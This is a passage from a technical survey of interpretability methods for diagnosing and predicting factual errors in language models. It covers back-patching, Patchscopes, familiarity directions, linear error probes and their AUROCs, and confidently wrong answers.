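The experiment used a readout called Patchscopes to find out when a model had identified Lennon. Patchscopes copies an activation into a second prompt, which contains short descriptions of things such as Syria and Samsung, and lets the model continue. If the model then describes John Lennon, the activation presumably identified him. Activations taken at the word "Imagine", or its equivalent in other questions, produced the right description for 41% to 78% of questions, almost always in the early layers.

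In Llama 3 8B, the intermediate name became readable at layer 8.9 on average when the model succeeded and at layer 11.9 when it failed, which fits the explanation. But in two of the six models, the name appeared slightly earlier in the failures, so the timing alone is weak evidence.

Biran and colleagues then gave the models a second chance to use the early layers, with a method they call back-patching. Suppose that the activation at "Imagine" identifies Lennon by layer 20. The researcher saves that activation, runs the same prompt again, and inserts the saved activation at the same position at layer 8:

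$$h_8 \leftarrow h_{20}$$

The remaining layers then run as usual. Layers 9 to 20 now start from an activation that already identifies Lennon, so running them again may supply the spouse's name. The model's weights don't change, and no one has to specify that the answer involves Lennon.

Back-patching corrected between 32% and 66% of the failures, depending on the model and on which position the researchers patched. However, a question counted as corrected if any choice of layers worked. A model with 32 layers offers 32 × 31 / 2 = 496 ways to move an activation from a later layer to an earlier one. If each had just a 0.1% chance of producing the right answer by luck, and the attempts were independent, at least one would succeed with a probability of

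$$1 - 0.999^{496} \approx 0.39$$

The attempts aren't independent, so the true chance of a lucky success might be much lower. Patching in activations from unrelated questions would help measure that chance. Biran and colleagues acknowledge that back-patching isn't a practical way to answer questions, because nobody knows beforehand which layers to choose.

Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues (2024) had tried a similar repair in *Patchscopes*. They gave Vicuna 13B questions such as who currently runs the company that created Visual Basic Script. They took the activation from the end of the phrase describing the company, which should identify Microsoft, and inserted it between "The current CEO of" and that phrase. They also blocked attention between the two parts of the question. In effect, the model then had to name the current CEO of Microsoft.

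On 46 questions where the model knew both facts, patching raised accuracy from 19.57% to 50%. Adding "Let's think step by step" to the prompt reached only 35.71%, but the comparison is unfair to written reasoning because the answer had to appear within 20 tokens, which leaves little room for steps, while patching got credit if any of about 1,600 layer pairs worked. The 35.71% also can't be a share of 46 questions (16 correct would be 34.8% and 17 would be 37.0%), so the two methods may not have been tested on the same questions. *Patchscopes* presents the result as a proof of concept, not as a rival to written steps.

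The obvious remedy is to let the model write out its steps. Once the model has written "Microsoft", that word enters the next pass at the first layer, so every layer can use it. This has the same purpose as back-patching but doesn't require choosing layers, and Biran and colleagues expect it to work far better than back-patching.

A developer might see the intermediate name, such as Lennon, appear at an unusually late layer compared with similar questions that the model answers correctly. The absence of the name is less informative. Patchscopes could often identify Lennon at early layers where the logit lens didn't list him among its top words, so a developer using the logit lens might wrongly conclude that the model never completed the first step.

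The swap tests in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* show that a newer model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, also works through intermediate concepts without writing them down. They don't show how often it fails because such a concept arrives late. A model that writes out its reasoning by default should have this problem less often, but turning that reasoning off to save time may bring the problem back.

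### An irrelevant association intrudes

Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, described a well-known case in October 2024. When asked whether 9.8 or 9.11 is bigger, the small open model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct chose 9.11. Transluce's tool, Monitor, shows which neurons (units in the MLPs) were important in a response and gives an automatically written description of what usually activates each one. Some of these neurons were related to the September 11 attacks, and others to Bible verses. When Transluce turned them off, the model gave the right answer.

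Either association could plausibly cause the mistake, since September 11 comes after September 8 and verse 11 comes after verse 8. Turning the neurons off also tests causation, so the evidence is better than a list of suggestive words. But the descriptions may be too narrow. A neuron that responds to Bible verses might also respond to numbered sections in a contract or versions of a program, where 9.11 also comes after 9.8. The developer would then be right that an irrelevant association had interfered but wrong about which one.

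Small changes to the question can help identify the cause of the error. For example, replacing 9.11 with 9.12 removes the reference to the September 11 attacks, but the new number still looks like a Bible verse. If the error disappears, the date is the more likely explanation, and if it remains, something about the format is probably the cause.

Names can have a similar effect. Mary Mallon, known as Typhoid Mary, was a cook who spread typhoid without falling ill and spent more than 20 years in quarantine. *Entity Recognition as a Selective Modulator* reports that her name moved isolation or quarantine to the top of Llama 3.1's list of public health actions, regardless of the laboratory results. The test was exploratory, and the paper presents the result as early evidence. It suggests a risk in using language models to assess people, because a patient or job applicant may share a name with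 someone famous.

An intruding association should be among the easiest of these errors to recognise in a readout, because words such as "verse" or "quarantine" stand out when they have nothing to do with the question. But a lens may not show the association, since Transluce found it by looking at neurons. Even if the words do appear, the model may not be using them.

The remedy depends on the association. For the numbers, the developer could write "9.80" instead of "9.8", say that both are decimals, or give the model a calculator. The calculator is the most reliable because the model no longer has to make the comparison. For the patient, replacing the name with a case number removes the cue.

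### A familiar name passes for a known fact

A model may recognise the name in a question without knowing the particular fact that the question asks for. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, studied how models register this kind of familiarity. They used sparse autoencoders, tools that approximate an activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned collection:

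$$h \approx b + a_1 d_1 + a_2 d_2 + \dots$$

Here each $d$ is a direction, each $a$ is the amount of it present, and $b$ is a constant vector. Most amounts are zero for any one activation, which makes it easier to tell what each direction responds to.

The researchers asked two small Gemma 2 models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They called a name known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and unknown if it got every fact wrong. Then they scored each direction by how much more often it was active for one group than the other. For example, a direction active for 80% of known names and 5% of unknown ones would score 0.75 as a sign of familiarity.

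One direction was active for known names of all four types, and another for unknown names. The "unknown" direction responded to a made-up player called Wilson Brown, the film title *20 Angry Men* and the misspelling "Michael Joordan". The last example suggests that developers might help the model retrieve the facts it learned about a name by checking the prompt for misspellings and correcting them.

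These directions also affect behaviour. Adding the "unknown" direction made the chat version of Gemma 2 2B decline almost every one of 100 questions about unknown names, and could make it decline a question about a famous basketball player. Adding the "known" direction made it invent an answer about Wilson Brown, whom it had previously declined to discuss. The additions were about twice the size of the activation itself, so they may have pushed the model into unusual states. In a gentler test, the researchers altered the model's weights so that no layer could write to the "unknown" direction. The model then declined far less often, which is better evidence that it normally uses this direction to decline. The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

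A name's familiarity seems to control whether the model retrieves facts about the person. Certain attention heads carry these facts from the name to the position where the answer begins. When the "unknown" direction was active, these heads drew less on the name, even if it was a familiar one.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) reports a related mechanism in a commercial model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. By default, the model declines to answer factual questions. When it recognises the name in a question, other features suppress that default, and the model answers. *Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model* calls this finding counter-intuitive, presumably because one would expect a system trained to continue text to answer unless it had a reason to decline.

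IBM's *Anthropic's microscope cracks open the AI black box* reports that Claude declined to answer a question about Michael Batkin, an invented person. When researchers artificially activated the features for a familiar name, Claude began to make things up.

The mechanism can also misfire without any interference. VentureBeat's *Anthropic scientists expose how AI actually thinks* explains that the model may recognise a name but lack the specific fact. It then produces a plausible answer instead of declining. This could explain why a model declines to discuss an obscure scientist yet confidently invents details about a famous one.

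A familiarity signal alone is weak evidence that an answer is right. A question about where a famous player was born and one about the player's first landlord contain the same name, so both should trigger the signal. A developer would also want to check whether one particular answer stands out in the middle layers. If several unrelated names appear there and none leads until the final layers, the model may be guessing. This seems a reasonable sign to look for, but it is a conjecture.

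Wrong answers may leave a more direct trace. Ferrando and colleagues examined the chat model Gemma 2B's activations just before it began to answer, excluding questions it declined. One direction separated wrong answers from right ones with an AUROC of 0.732, which is useful but far from decisive. On ordinary text, the same direction was active on phrases about missing information, such as a report that a fire's cause was still under investigation.

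A model's activations can clearly distinguish answerable questions from unanswerable ones even when the model answers both. *Abstention Geometry* reports that a probe on Llama 3.1 8B could tell them apart with 97.4% balanced accuracy by layer 15, yet the model declined to answer only 24.4% of the unanswerable questions. Asking the model whether it is sure may not help. When Ferrando and colleagues asked Gemma 2 2B if it was sure it knew a name, it leaned towards "yes" even for unfamiliar names.

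The best remedy is to retrieve a source that contains the missing fact. If none is available, the prompt can explicitly allow "I don't know" as an answer. That may make the model decline more often, but it could also make it decline questions it would have answered correctly.

### The model has learned a falsehood

The errors so far all arise during processing. A model can also be wrong because it learned something false and retrieved it correctly. The name is familiar, the model retrieves the claim easily, and the prediction may settle early with no strong competing answer.

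Wrong answers learned from false training documents are the hardest kind to detect. Suppose a bridge opened in 1932 in one world and 1934 in another, but the training documents are the same in both worlds and all give 1932. Two models that go through identical training on these documents end up with identical weights. When someone asks when the bridge opened, both models compute identical activations and answer "1932", which is right only in the first world. Any score that depends only on the activations must be the same for both models, so it can't tell the right answer from the wrong one.

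This argument applies only when the training data contains no sign that the claim is false. Usually some documents contradict a falsehood, so the model may also encode a competing true answer. A probe might also learn to flag subjects that attract myths, or styles of claim that are often wrong. How much these clues help has to be measured, as in studies of the confident errors that activation scores miss.

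Such falsehoods may come from Minerva-7B's training data, much of which is web text, where many pages credit a painting or a novel to the wrong person. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* points out that removing duplicates doesn't remove these mistakes, because they occur independently on different pages. The study's results don't test this hypothesis, because the falsehoods it examined came from the prompts and not from the model's memory. The J-lens found no true name for four of the errors, but it may have missed it.

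A developer who inspects a learned falsehood may therefore see nothing unusual. "1932" would rank first in the readouts, and swapping it for "1934" would probably change the answer. That change would confirm that the model uses the date, but not that the date is correct.

Rewording the prompt is unlikely to help, and having the model write out its steps may only add a convincing explanation for the wrong date. The developer needs information from outside the model, such as a reliable document or a database. Halawi and colleagues identified a model's tendency to follow the prompt over what it learned as a problem, but that tendency is useful here, provided the document is right.

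### Telling the errors apart

A developer can sometimes choose a remedy without reading activations. Changing the input in a few ways often narrows down the cause of a wrong answer, and this works on hosted models too.

| Test | Result | Likely cause | Remedy to try first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the bare question, without samples, background or assumed facts | The answer becomes right | Something in the prompt displaced it | Reword the prompt or remove the misleading part |
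| Ask for each step separately | Every step is right | An intermediate step arrived too late | Have the model write out its steps |
| Change a name or number that shouldn't matter | The answer becomes right | An irrelevant association intruded | Add context, remove the cue or provide a tool |
| Ask for other facts about the same name | The model knows the well-known ones | It recognises the name but lacks this fact | Retrieve a source |
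| Compare the answer with a reliable source | The answer is wrong however the developer asks | The model may have learned a falsehood | Retrieve a source |

The tests suggest a cause but don't establish it. Biran and colleagues selected failures in which the model got both steps right separately, and in 34% to 68% of them the answer stayed wrong under every back-patch. Some of these failures may have had a different cause, such as an association between the song and another musician. In that case, reading a minimal pair might help.

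Inspecting activations is most likely to help with the first three causes in the table, where it may reveal a displaced answer, a late intermediate step or an out-of-place word. The evidence for this comes mostly from small models, and every model in the studies of these failures dates from 2024 or earlier. Current models make many of these mistakes less often, so a developer may have to look for the same patterns in harder questions.

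The last two causes are hard to tell apart because a model can repeat an invented date as consistently as one it learned. But the developer doesn't have to distinguish them before acting, since both require a source outside the model.

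## Estimating from activations whether an answer is wrong

A company whose model answers thousands of questions a day can't have someone read word lists for every reply, so it needs an error score that software can compare with a threshold. The usual way to get one is to train a probe on past answers to recognize activations that tend to accompany mistakes. Probes often predict errors better than the model's stated confidence does, but stated confidence is a weak baseline. It is more useful to measure how much a probe adds to token probabilities or answer length, which a developer can get with almost no extra work.

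### Building a probe

The developer starts with a set of questions whose answers are known, preferably one where the model gets many right and many wrong, since the probe needs many examples of both. For each question, the developer runs the model, saves the activation at one layer and one position, and grades the answer. Exact matching would mark "Samuel Clemens" wrong if the answer key has "Mark Twain", so researchers often have another model do the grading.

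The probe then estimates the chance of an error from the activation $h$:

$$p(\text{wrong}) = \sigma(w \cdot h + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

The vector $w$ has one weight for each coordinate of the activation, and $b$ is a constant. The sigmoid function, $\sigma$, turns any number into a probability. Training adjusts $w$ and $b$ to make the estimates high for wrong answers and low for right ones. A simpler method sets $w$ to the average activation for wrong answers minus the average for right ones, and chooses $b$ so that the point midway between the two averages gets a probability of 0.5.

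Suppose activations had only two coordinates. Four right answers have activations (0, 3), (2, 3), (1, 2) and (1, 4), which average (1, 3). Four wrong answers have (2, 2), (4, 2), (3, 1) and (3, 3), which average (3, 2). The difference is $w$ = (2, −1). At the midpoint, (2, 2.5), the product $w \cdot h$ is 1.5, so $b$ is −1.5 and the probe is

$$p(\text{wrong}) = \sigma(2h_1 - h_2 - 1.5)$$

The developer tries the probe on four new answers. Two are wrong, with activations (3, 2) and (1, 2), and two are right, with (1, 3) and (2, 3). For the first, the sum is 6 − 2 − 1.5 = 2.5, which gives a probability of 0.92. The other three get 0.18, 0.08 and 0.38, in that order. The probe ranks three of the four wrong-right pairs correctly, so its AUROC is 0.75. It scores the wrong answer at (1, 2) lower than the right answer at (2, 3), so any threshold that stops that wrong answer also stops the right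 one.

The new answers matter because a probe can look perfect on its training data. With 5,000 coordinates, a linear probe can almost always separate 5,000 answers into any two groups, even if the labels were random. The test questions therefore have to be new, and so do the questions used to choose the layer. If the model answers each question several times, all of its answers to one question should go in the same set, because otherwise the probe may only recognise the question.

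Testing on a different dataset is harder still. If a trivia dataset contains many difficult questions about opera, a probe could score well by flagging any question about opera, which wouldn't help with questions about tax.

### After the question, before the answer

The earliest useful place to read activations is the end of the question, after the model has read it but before it starts to answer. In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) tested probes there on six open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They used the difference between averages, as in the example above, and trained each probe only on trivia questions. They then tested it on the countries that cities belong to, the birth years of notable people, Olympic gold medals, simple sums, and GSM8K, a collection of school maths word problems.

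The probe had two rivals. One was the model's stated confidence. The other was a classifier that never saw the model's activations. It received a numerical summary of the question's text, made by a separate OpenAI model, and learned from the same graded trivia answers which questions the model tended to get wrong. Averaged over the six models, the AUROCs were:

| Test questions | Probe | Question text | Stated confidence |
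|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.57 |
| Birth years | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| Cities | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.63 |
| Simple sums | 0.83 | 0.44 | 0.61 |
| Olympic medals | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.55 |
| Mathematics word problems | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.54 |

On trivia, the text classifier did slightly better than the probe, so a developer whose questions all come from one familiar source might not need activations. On the other factual questions and the simple sums, the probe beat both other methods in 22 of 24 comparisons. In one of the exceptions, Llama 3.3 70B's stated confidence scored 0.913 on the sums, compared with 0.835 for the probe.

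For the word problems, none of these methods worked much better than guessing. The results on sums show that these models can anticipate some mistakes in mathematics. Word problems are probably harder to predict partly because they take several steps, and at the end of the question the model hasn't yet reached the step where it will make a mistake. But probes trained on a dataset's own questions did reasonably well on every dataset, including this one, so the activations do contain some information about which word problems will go wrong. That information apparently isn't in the direction that works for trivia.

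A probe trained on about 160 graded answers performed fairly well, and one trained on 2,560 did as well as one trained on the full set of more than 48,000. The best layer to probe was usually between the middle and the end of the model.

Two things make the results look a little better than they are. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues graded "I don't know" as a wrong answer, and the probe gave these replies its most extreme scores, so part of its success came from predicting refusals, which anyone can spot by reading the reply. The comparison also leaves out token probability and agreement across samples, since neither exists before the model answers. That is fair for a system that has to decide early, for instance whether to send the question to a stronger model. If the developer can wait for the answer, both measures become available, and they are harder for the probe to beat.

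### At the first token of the answer

In *LLM Microscope*, Liu, Jain and colleagues (2025) trained a random forest, which combines the votes of many small decision trees, instead of a linear probe. They used the activation at the first token of the model's output. They tested six models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, with 3 to 13 billion parameters, on 6,557 trivia questions from TriviaQA and on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects. For MMLU, they used about 14,000 questions for training and 1,531 for testing.

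The classifier was right about 75% of the time, but much of that accuracy is possible without reading the activations. If a model answers 70% of questions correctly, a classifier that labels every answer "correct" is right 70% of the time. On trivia, always guessing the more common outcome scored 63% on average across the six models, while the classifier using activations scored 74%. On MMLU, the scores were 62% and 74%. These are gains of 11 and 12 percentage points, but the gain for Gemma 2 9B on trivia was only five.

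The activations' AUROCs are lower than one might expect from the accuracy figures. They averaged 0.68 on trivia and 0.70 on MMLU, compared with 0.64 and 0.57 when the researchers showed the model its own answer and asked how confident it was. On trivia, though, Llama 3 8B's stated confidence had a higher AUROC than its activations, 0.783 to 0.647. The activation figures are for each model's best layer, so they are inflated if the researchers used the test questions to choose it.

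Reading at the first token is faster than waiting for the whole answer, but it isn't clearly better than reading at the end of the question. The two studies used different classifiers and different versions of the trivia questions, so their scores don't show which position is better.

### At the tokens that carry the answer

In the reply "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city", only replacing "Hartford" would change whether the answer is correct. Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) called such a token the exact answer token in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*. They used an instruction-tuned model to find these tokens in the replies of four open models on ten datasets, and trained a linear probe on the activations at those tokens.

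On trivia, the probe for the instruction-tuned Mistral model had an AUROC of 0.76 at the end of the question, 0.71 at the last token of the reply and 0.85 at the exact answer. Across most datasets, the signal was strong just after the question, faded as the reply began, peaked at the answer and rose again slightly at the end. For Llama 3 8B, position mattered less on trivia, with AUROCs of 0.77, 0.81 and 0.83 at the same three positions.

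Output-based scores also improve when they use only the exact answer tokens, so a fair comparison with probes uses that version. One common score is the model's confidence in its least certain token. On Mistral's replies to trivia questions, this score had an AUROC of 0.63 over the full reply and 0.75 over the exact answer tokens alone. The fair comparison reduces the probe's lead from 0.22 to 0.10, so more than half of the apparent gain came from ignoring the rest of the reply. For Llama, the fair lead was only 0.04.

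The probe's lead was mostly larger on the other two datasets in the main comparison. On mathematics questions it beat the best output-based score by 0.21 for Mistral and 0.06 for Llama. On Winobias, which tests whether stereotypes about gender and jobs mislead a model about whom a pronoun refers to, it led by 0.33 and 0.30 respectively. Token probabilities were close to useless there, presumably because the models give stereotyped answers high probability. But a probe at the end of the question already scored 0.82 and 0.80 respectively. Much of the signal may therefore be that some sentences are more likely to cause the mistake, which a classifier given only the text might also detect.

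In more recent results on the same kind of token, the gain varied widely with the questions. *Two Pathways to Truthfulness* (Luo, Peng and colleagues, 2026) compared a plain probe with the same least-confident-token score. For Llama 3 8B, the probe's AUROC was higher by 0.03 on PopQA, whose questions cover both famous and obscure subjects, by 0.07 on TriviaQA, and by 0.21 on HotpotQA, whose questions require two facts. For a Mistral model on PopQA, the difference was 0.003. The model's own estimate of whether its answer was true had an AUROC between 0.45 and 0.58 throughout.

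Luo and colleagues also investigated what such a probe relies on. When they blocked later positions from attending to the key words of the question, the probe's estimate shifted sharply for some answers and hardly moved for others. When they ran the model on the answer alone, without the question, the estimates in the second group still hardly moved. A probe can evidently classify an answer as wrong without any information about the question.

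A probe can judge some answers without relying on the question, because some answers look unlikely to be right for any question. When the probe's verdict did depend on the question, the answer tended to concern a popular subject and to be right more often. For obscure subjects, the probe relied more on the answer alone and may have been judging little more than its plausibility. Luo and colleagues used this distinction to adjust how strongly the answer attends to the question before the probe reads it, which raised AUROCs by 0.03 to 0.09 over the plain probe.

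In these studies, the best place to read activations is at the tokens of the exact answer, but the model must first have written the answer, and something must locate those tokens. A reply with six claims also needs six scores. Orgad and colleagues' main comparison leaves out agreement across samples, the natural alternative for a developer willing to use more computation.

### The path across layers

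All of these probes use one layer at a time. A lens shows how the prediction develops from layer to layer, and it seems reasonable to expect that an uncertain model's prediction will keep changing into later layers. If so, a late settling layer would be a warning sign that requires no training on graded answers.

Kim, Yoo and Oh (2025), in *On the Effect of Uncertainty on Layer-wise Inference Dynamics*, used the tuned lens to test whether wrong answers settle later, on five models and 11 multiple-choice datasets. They did tend to, but only slightly. The researchers report that 97% of the correlations between being wrong and settling late were positive and 80% were below 0.3. By my count of the 85 correlations they list, those figures are 95% and 68%, and the highest correlation is 0.484.

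A correlation of 0.3 makes a poor detector. If half the answers are wrong and settling layers follow a bell curve in each group, it corresponds to an AUROC of about

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\sqrt{2}\,r}{\sqrt{1 - r^2}}\right) = \Phi(0.44) \approx 0.67$$

where $r$ is the correlation and $\Phi$ gives the share of a standard bell curve below a value. At 0.2, which is more typical of these results, the AUROC is about 0.61.

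The rest of the path doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones well either. The probability of the eventual answer jumped abruptly at about the same layers for both. After the jump, it stayed lower for wrong answers, but that difference remains at the last layer, where anyone with access to token probabilities can see it.

Combining many features of the path works better than using a single activation. Besides raw activations, Liu and colleagues gave their classifier logit lens measurements from every layer, including how spread out the probabilities were and how highly the layer ranked the token the model eventually chose. The AUROC averaged 0.81 on trivia and 0.80 on MMLU, compared with 0.68 and 0.70 for a single activation. The difference is partly because the classifier had measurements from every position in the answer, while the single activation came only from the first token.

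The most important features came from the final layer, and these are measures of the model's output probabilities. For every model, though, classifiers trained on the earlier layers still beat classifiers trained on the final layer alone. The path therefore seems to add some information, but a developer should probably start with the output probabilities and treat the earlier layers as an extra. The settling layer by itself omits most of the information in the path.

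### Measuring doubt with the vocabulary

A probe needs graded answers, and collecting them is often the most tedious part. *U-Space* (Braun, Loose and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by looking for directions in the activations that are linked to words of doubt. It finds them with the Jacobian lens, which links each word in the vocabulary to a direction.

They took 61 words that express uncertainty, such as "ambiguous", "contradictory" and "dubious", and 348 that express certainty, such as "doubtless", from two published lists. A separate language model sorted them into four categories: ambiguity, missing information, conflicting evidence and general uncertainty. After dropping words that weren't single tokens, they computed the direction for each remaining word $a$ at a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model:

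$$g_a = J_\ell^{\top} u_a$$

Here $J_\ell$ is the lens's average Jacobian and $u_a$ is the word's row in the unembedding matrix. The formula omits a fixed rescaling of the coordinates. In each category, they averaged the directions for the doubt words and subtracted the average for the certainty words, which removes whatever the two sets have in common. They then made the four resulting directions perpendicular to each other.

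For a model that reasons in writing before it answers, the method takes the activation at the marker that ends the reasoning. It measures how far that activation points along each of the four directions, and rescales the four measurements to a vector $\alpha$ of length 1. The amount of doubt is

$$A = \sqrt{\sum_{c=1}^{4} \log^2\!\left(1 + e^{2\alpha_c}\right)}$$

If the activation points equally towards doubt in all four categories, each $\alpha_c$ is 0.5, each logarithm is 1.31 and $A$ is 2.63. If it points equally towards certainty, each $\alpha_c$ is −0.5 and $A$ is 0.63. The final score is $A$ multiplied by the average entropy of the model's next-token predictions during its reasoning. Entropy is a standard measure of how spread out those predictions are. With an average entropy of 0.5, the final scores in these two cases would be 1.31 and 0.31.

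Because of the rescaling, $A$ depends only on the balance between the categories, so an activation with a little doubt can get the same $A$ as one with a lot.

Braun and colleagues tested the score on three open reasoning models with roughly 24 to 31 billion parameters: Gemma 4, Qwen3.5 and Magistral. They used 1,000 questions from each of four benchmarks, which cover academic subjects (MMLU-Pro), olympiad mathematics (Omni-MATH), graduate-level knowledge (SuperGPQA) and trivia (TriviaQA). Wrong answers tend to follow longer reasoning, so they also sorted the answers into ten groups by length and averaged the AUROCs within the groups. Averaged over models and benchmarks, the results were:

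| Score | AUROC | AUROC at similar lengths | Extra time per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| U-Space score | 0.71 | 0.69 | under 0.001 s |
| Its activation part ($A$) alone | 0.71 | 0.67 | under 0.001 s |
| Average token entropy | 0.67 | 0.66 | under 0.001 s |
| Average token log-probability | 0.67 | 0.65 | under 0.001 s |
| Semantic entropy, ten answers | 0.68 | 0.66 | at least 55.6 s |
| Asking the model if its answer is true | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.3 s |
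| Length of the output | 0.69 | 0.52 | under 0.001 s |

Among answers of similar length, the activations add about 0.03 to what token entropy provides. The gain is modest but consistent across the three models, at 0.06 for Magistral and 0.02 for each of the other two. Using the activations takes almost no extra compute once the lens is fitted. Semantic entropy did no better than token entropy and required ten more answers.

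The length-matched column shows what the activations contain beyond length, but a deployed system can use length too. Counting tokens alone would have scored 0.69, which is 0.02 below the U-Space score. The main results don't include a score that combines length with token entropy, which would be the obvious next comparison. The combined U-Space score also isn't always the best choice. Without length matching, it did worse for Magistral (0.66) than the activation part alone (0.69) or output length (0.68).

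An ordinary word readout rarely shows what the score detects. When Braun and colleagues applied the J-lens at the same position, the uncertainty words appeared among its top 15 tokens in at most 0.1% of cases. They appeared in the top 100 in 10% of cases for Gemma 4 and about 1% for the other models. A developer who searched those lists for "uncertain" would nearly always wrongly conclude that the signal was absent.

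Graded answers still help when available. A linear probe trained on 256 of them, with another 256 used to choose settings, averaged 0.81, 0.79 and 0.75 on the three models, compared with 0.73, 0.74 and 0.66 for the U-Space score. The probe's lead disappeared on benchmarks it wasn't trained on.

### Does the probe detect errors or hard questions?

A probe could achieve a good AUROC by recognising hard questions, without detecting anything about the particular answer. It would still be useful as a warning, but a developer could often estimate difficulty from the question's text instead of the activations. Several studies from 2026 have compared probes with such text-based methods, and the probes' advantage is mostly small.

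*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) used a baseline that predicted errors from features of the prompt, including the question's difficulty category. Using activations improved predictions of whether an answer was right by 2.4 percentage points overall but worsened them by 2.5 points on obscure questions, and both differences were within the noise. Activations helped much more in predicting whether the model would refuse to answer or make something up, with a gain of 7.4 points over a classifier based on the prompt's words.

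The explanation there is persuasive. The model's own computation determines whether it refuses, so the activations must contain that decision at some point. But the model may not represent whether its answer is correct, because that also depends on the world, as with the bridge whose opening date every training document gets wrong.

Longer reasoning gives a probe more to work with, but it also helps methods that don't use activations. In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026), a probe that followed the activations through each step of the reasoning had an AUROC of 0.81 on models of two sizes, compared with 0.78 and 0.77 for a classifier using features of the text. The difference was statistically significant but smaller than the margin the study had set. For code, *A Heckler in the Hidden State* (2026) found an even smaller advantage on DiffuCoder,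 a model that writes code by refining a whole draft instead of adding one token at a time. The probe scored 0.842 and token entropy scored 0.838. On the more conventional Qwen2.5-Coder, the probe did worse than token probability, scoring 0.677 against 0.703.

Difficulty can't explain a probe's success when it compares two answers to the same question. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) studied models that run the same layers repeatedly. Across different questions, activations from early in the reasoning added little to a baseline that included difficulty, length, and token confidence. But they could still separate a right answer from a wrong one to the same question. If that holds for ordinary models, a probe may be more useful for choosing among several drafts than for identifying which questions the model is likely to get wrong.

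Before relying on a probe, a developer can run a similar comparison on the company's own questions. The developer fits a simple classifier on the question's text, the answer's length and the token probabilities, then fits a second version that also includes the probe's score, and tests both on new questions. If adding the score only raises the AUROC from 0.78 to 0.79, the probe probably isn't worth maintaining, even if it has a high AUROC on its own.

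## Confident errors that activation scores miss

A probe would be most useful for answers like "hydrogen gas", where the model's probability and its repeated samples both suggest that nothing is wrong. Developers hope that a model registers such an error internally even when its output shows no doubt. The argument for this hope has three premises:

1. The activations behind a confidently wrong answer differ from those behind a confidently right one.
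2. A readout can find the difference.
3. The difference is the same for new questions, so a readout fitted to past mistakes will also catch future ones.

If all three are true, a developer can catch errors that the output doesn't reveal. The evidence suggests that a probe can detect many confident errors. But some produce activations very similar to those of correct recall, and a probe trained on one kind of question often does worse on another.

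### Why a good average proves little

Most studies of probes report one score for all errors. Liu and colleagues, for example, didn't separate confident answers from uncertain ones. An average like this mostly reflects the most common errors.

Suppose that a model gives 800 right answers and 200 wrong ones, and that the developer sets the threshold so that the probe flags 10% of the right answers. All the figures in this table are invented:

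| Wrong answers | Number | AUROC against all right answers | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertain | 160 | 0.93 | 126 (79%) |
| Confident | 40 | 0.58 | 6 (15%) |
| All | 200 | 0.86 | 132 (66%) |

The overall AUROC is the average of the two groups, weighted by their size: 0.8 × 0.93 + 0.2 × 0.58 = 0.86. It looks good even though the probe is barely better than guessing on confident errors. The probe misses 34 errors in each group, so confident errors are a fifth of all errors but half of the missed ones. Token probability alone would probably have caught many of the uncertain errors.

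A probe can be scored separately on confident answers, but the result depends on which right answers the confident errors are compared with. A probe that only measures the model's uncertainty would do worse than guessing if the comparison included all right answers, because some of them are hesitant and would get higher error scores. If the comparison included only confident right answers, the probe would score about 0.5, the same as guessing. The second comparison is a better test of whether a probe adds anything when the model is confident.

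In *HACK*, Simhi and colleagues introduce a metric for one part of this group, the confident errors that models make when they have the right answer available. They put the share of such errors at 9% to 43%. Some methods for reducing errors did well on average but failed disproportionately on these cases.

### When the model has the right answer

The hydrochloric acid question comes from *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, in which Simhi and colleagues designed experiments to isolate such errors. They tested base and instruction-tuned versions of Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, along with the larger Gemma 2 27B, on factual questions from TriviaQA and Natural Questions. Each model had answered the same questions correctly without the preamble, so ignorance can't explain the mistakes.

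The researchers tried withholding uncertain answers based on token probability, agreement between samples, or the average unpredictability of the outputs. All three methods let through a substantial share of the errors, and agreement between samples did worst. Gemma 2 27B gave wrong answers with about as much certainty as the 9-billion-parameter version, and in some cases slightly more.

These results show that confidence measures fail, but not whether activation scores do, because the first version of the paper didn't test a probe. The final version, from November 2025, adds a probe-based method that Simhi and colleagues found works better on these errors than existing methods. In *HACK*, probes designed for such errors beat general-purpose methods by only 1% to 5%.

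Two papers offer further evidence that a model can have the right answer internally without giving it. *Inside-Out* (2025) reports that, for 7.2% of questions on average, a model's internal scores ranked a right answer above every wrong one even though the model never produced that answer in 1,000 attempts. *Do LLMs Know about Hallucination?* (2024) reports that when models were given a right and a wrong answer to the same question, their activations responded differently to the two.

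However, in both studies the researchers supplied the answers to compare. A developer checking a live reply has only the answer the model gave. Even if the model would score "hydrogen chloride" higher than "hydrogen gas", the developer can't compare the two scores until someone thinks of "hydrogen chloride".

### False answers that look like recall

A model that has learned to link Barack Obama with Chicago, where he lived and worked, may complete "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago" instead of "Honolulu". The link is real but doesn't answer the question. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) calls this an associated hallucination. People make this kind of mistake too. The paper itself gives "Obama studied in Chicago" as an example of a true completion, but he taught law there and studied elsewhere.

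The researchers asked LLaMA-3-8B and Mistral-7B 12,293 questions built from Wikidata, a public database of facts. For each wrong answer, they stopped later positions from attending to the name in the question and measured how much the model's prediction changed. If the change was larger than the average for right answers, they counted the error as associated. When a model gives a made-up birthplace for someone it has no stored facts about, its prediction depends less on the name, so the error counts as unassociated.

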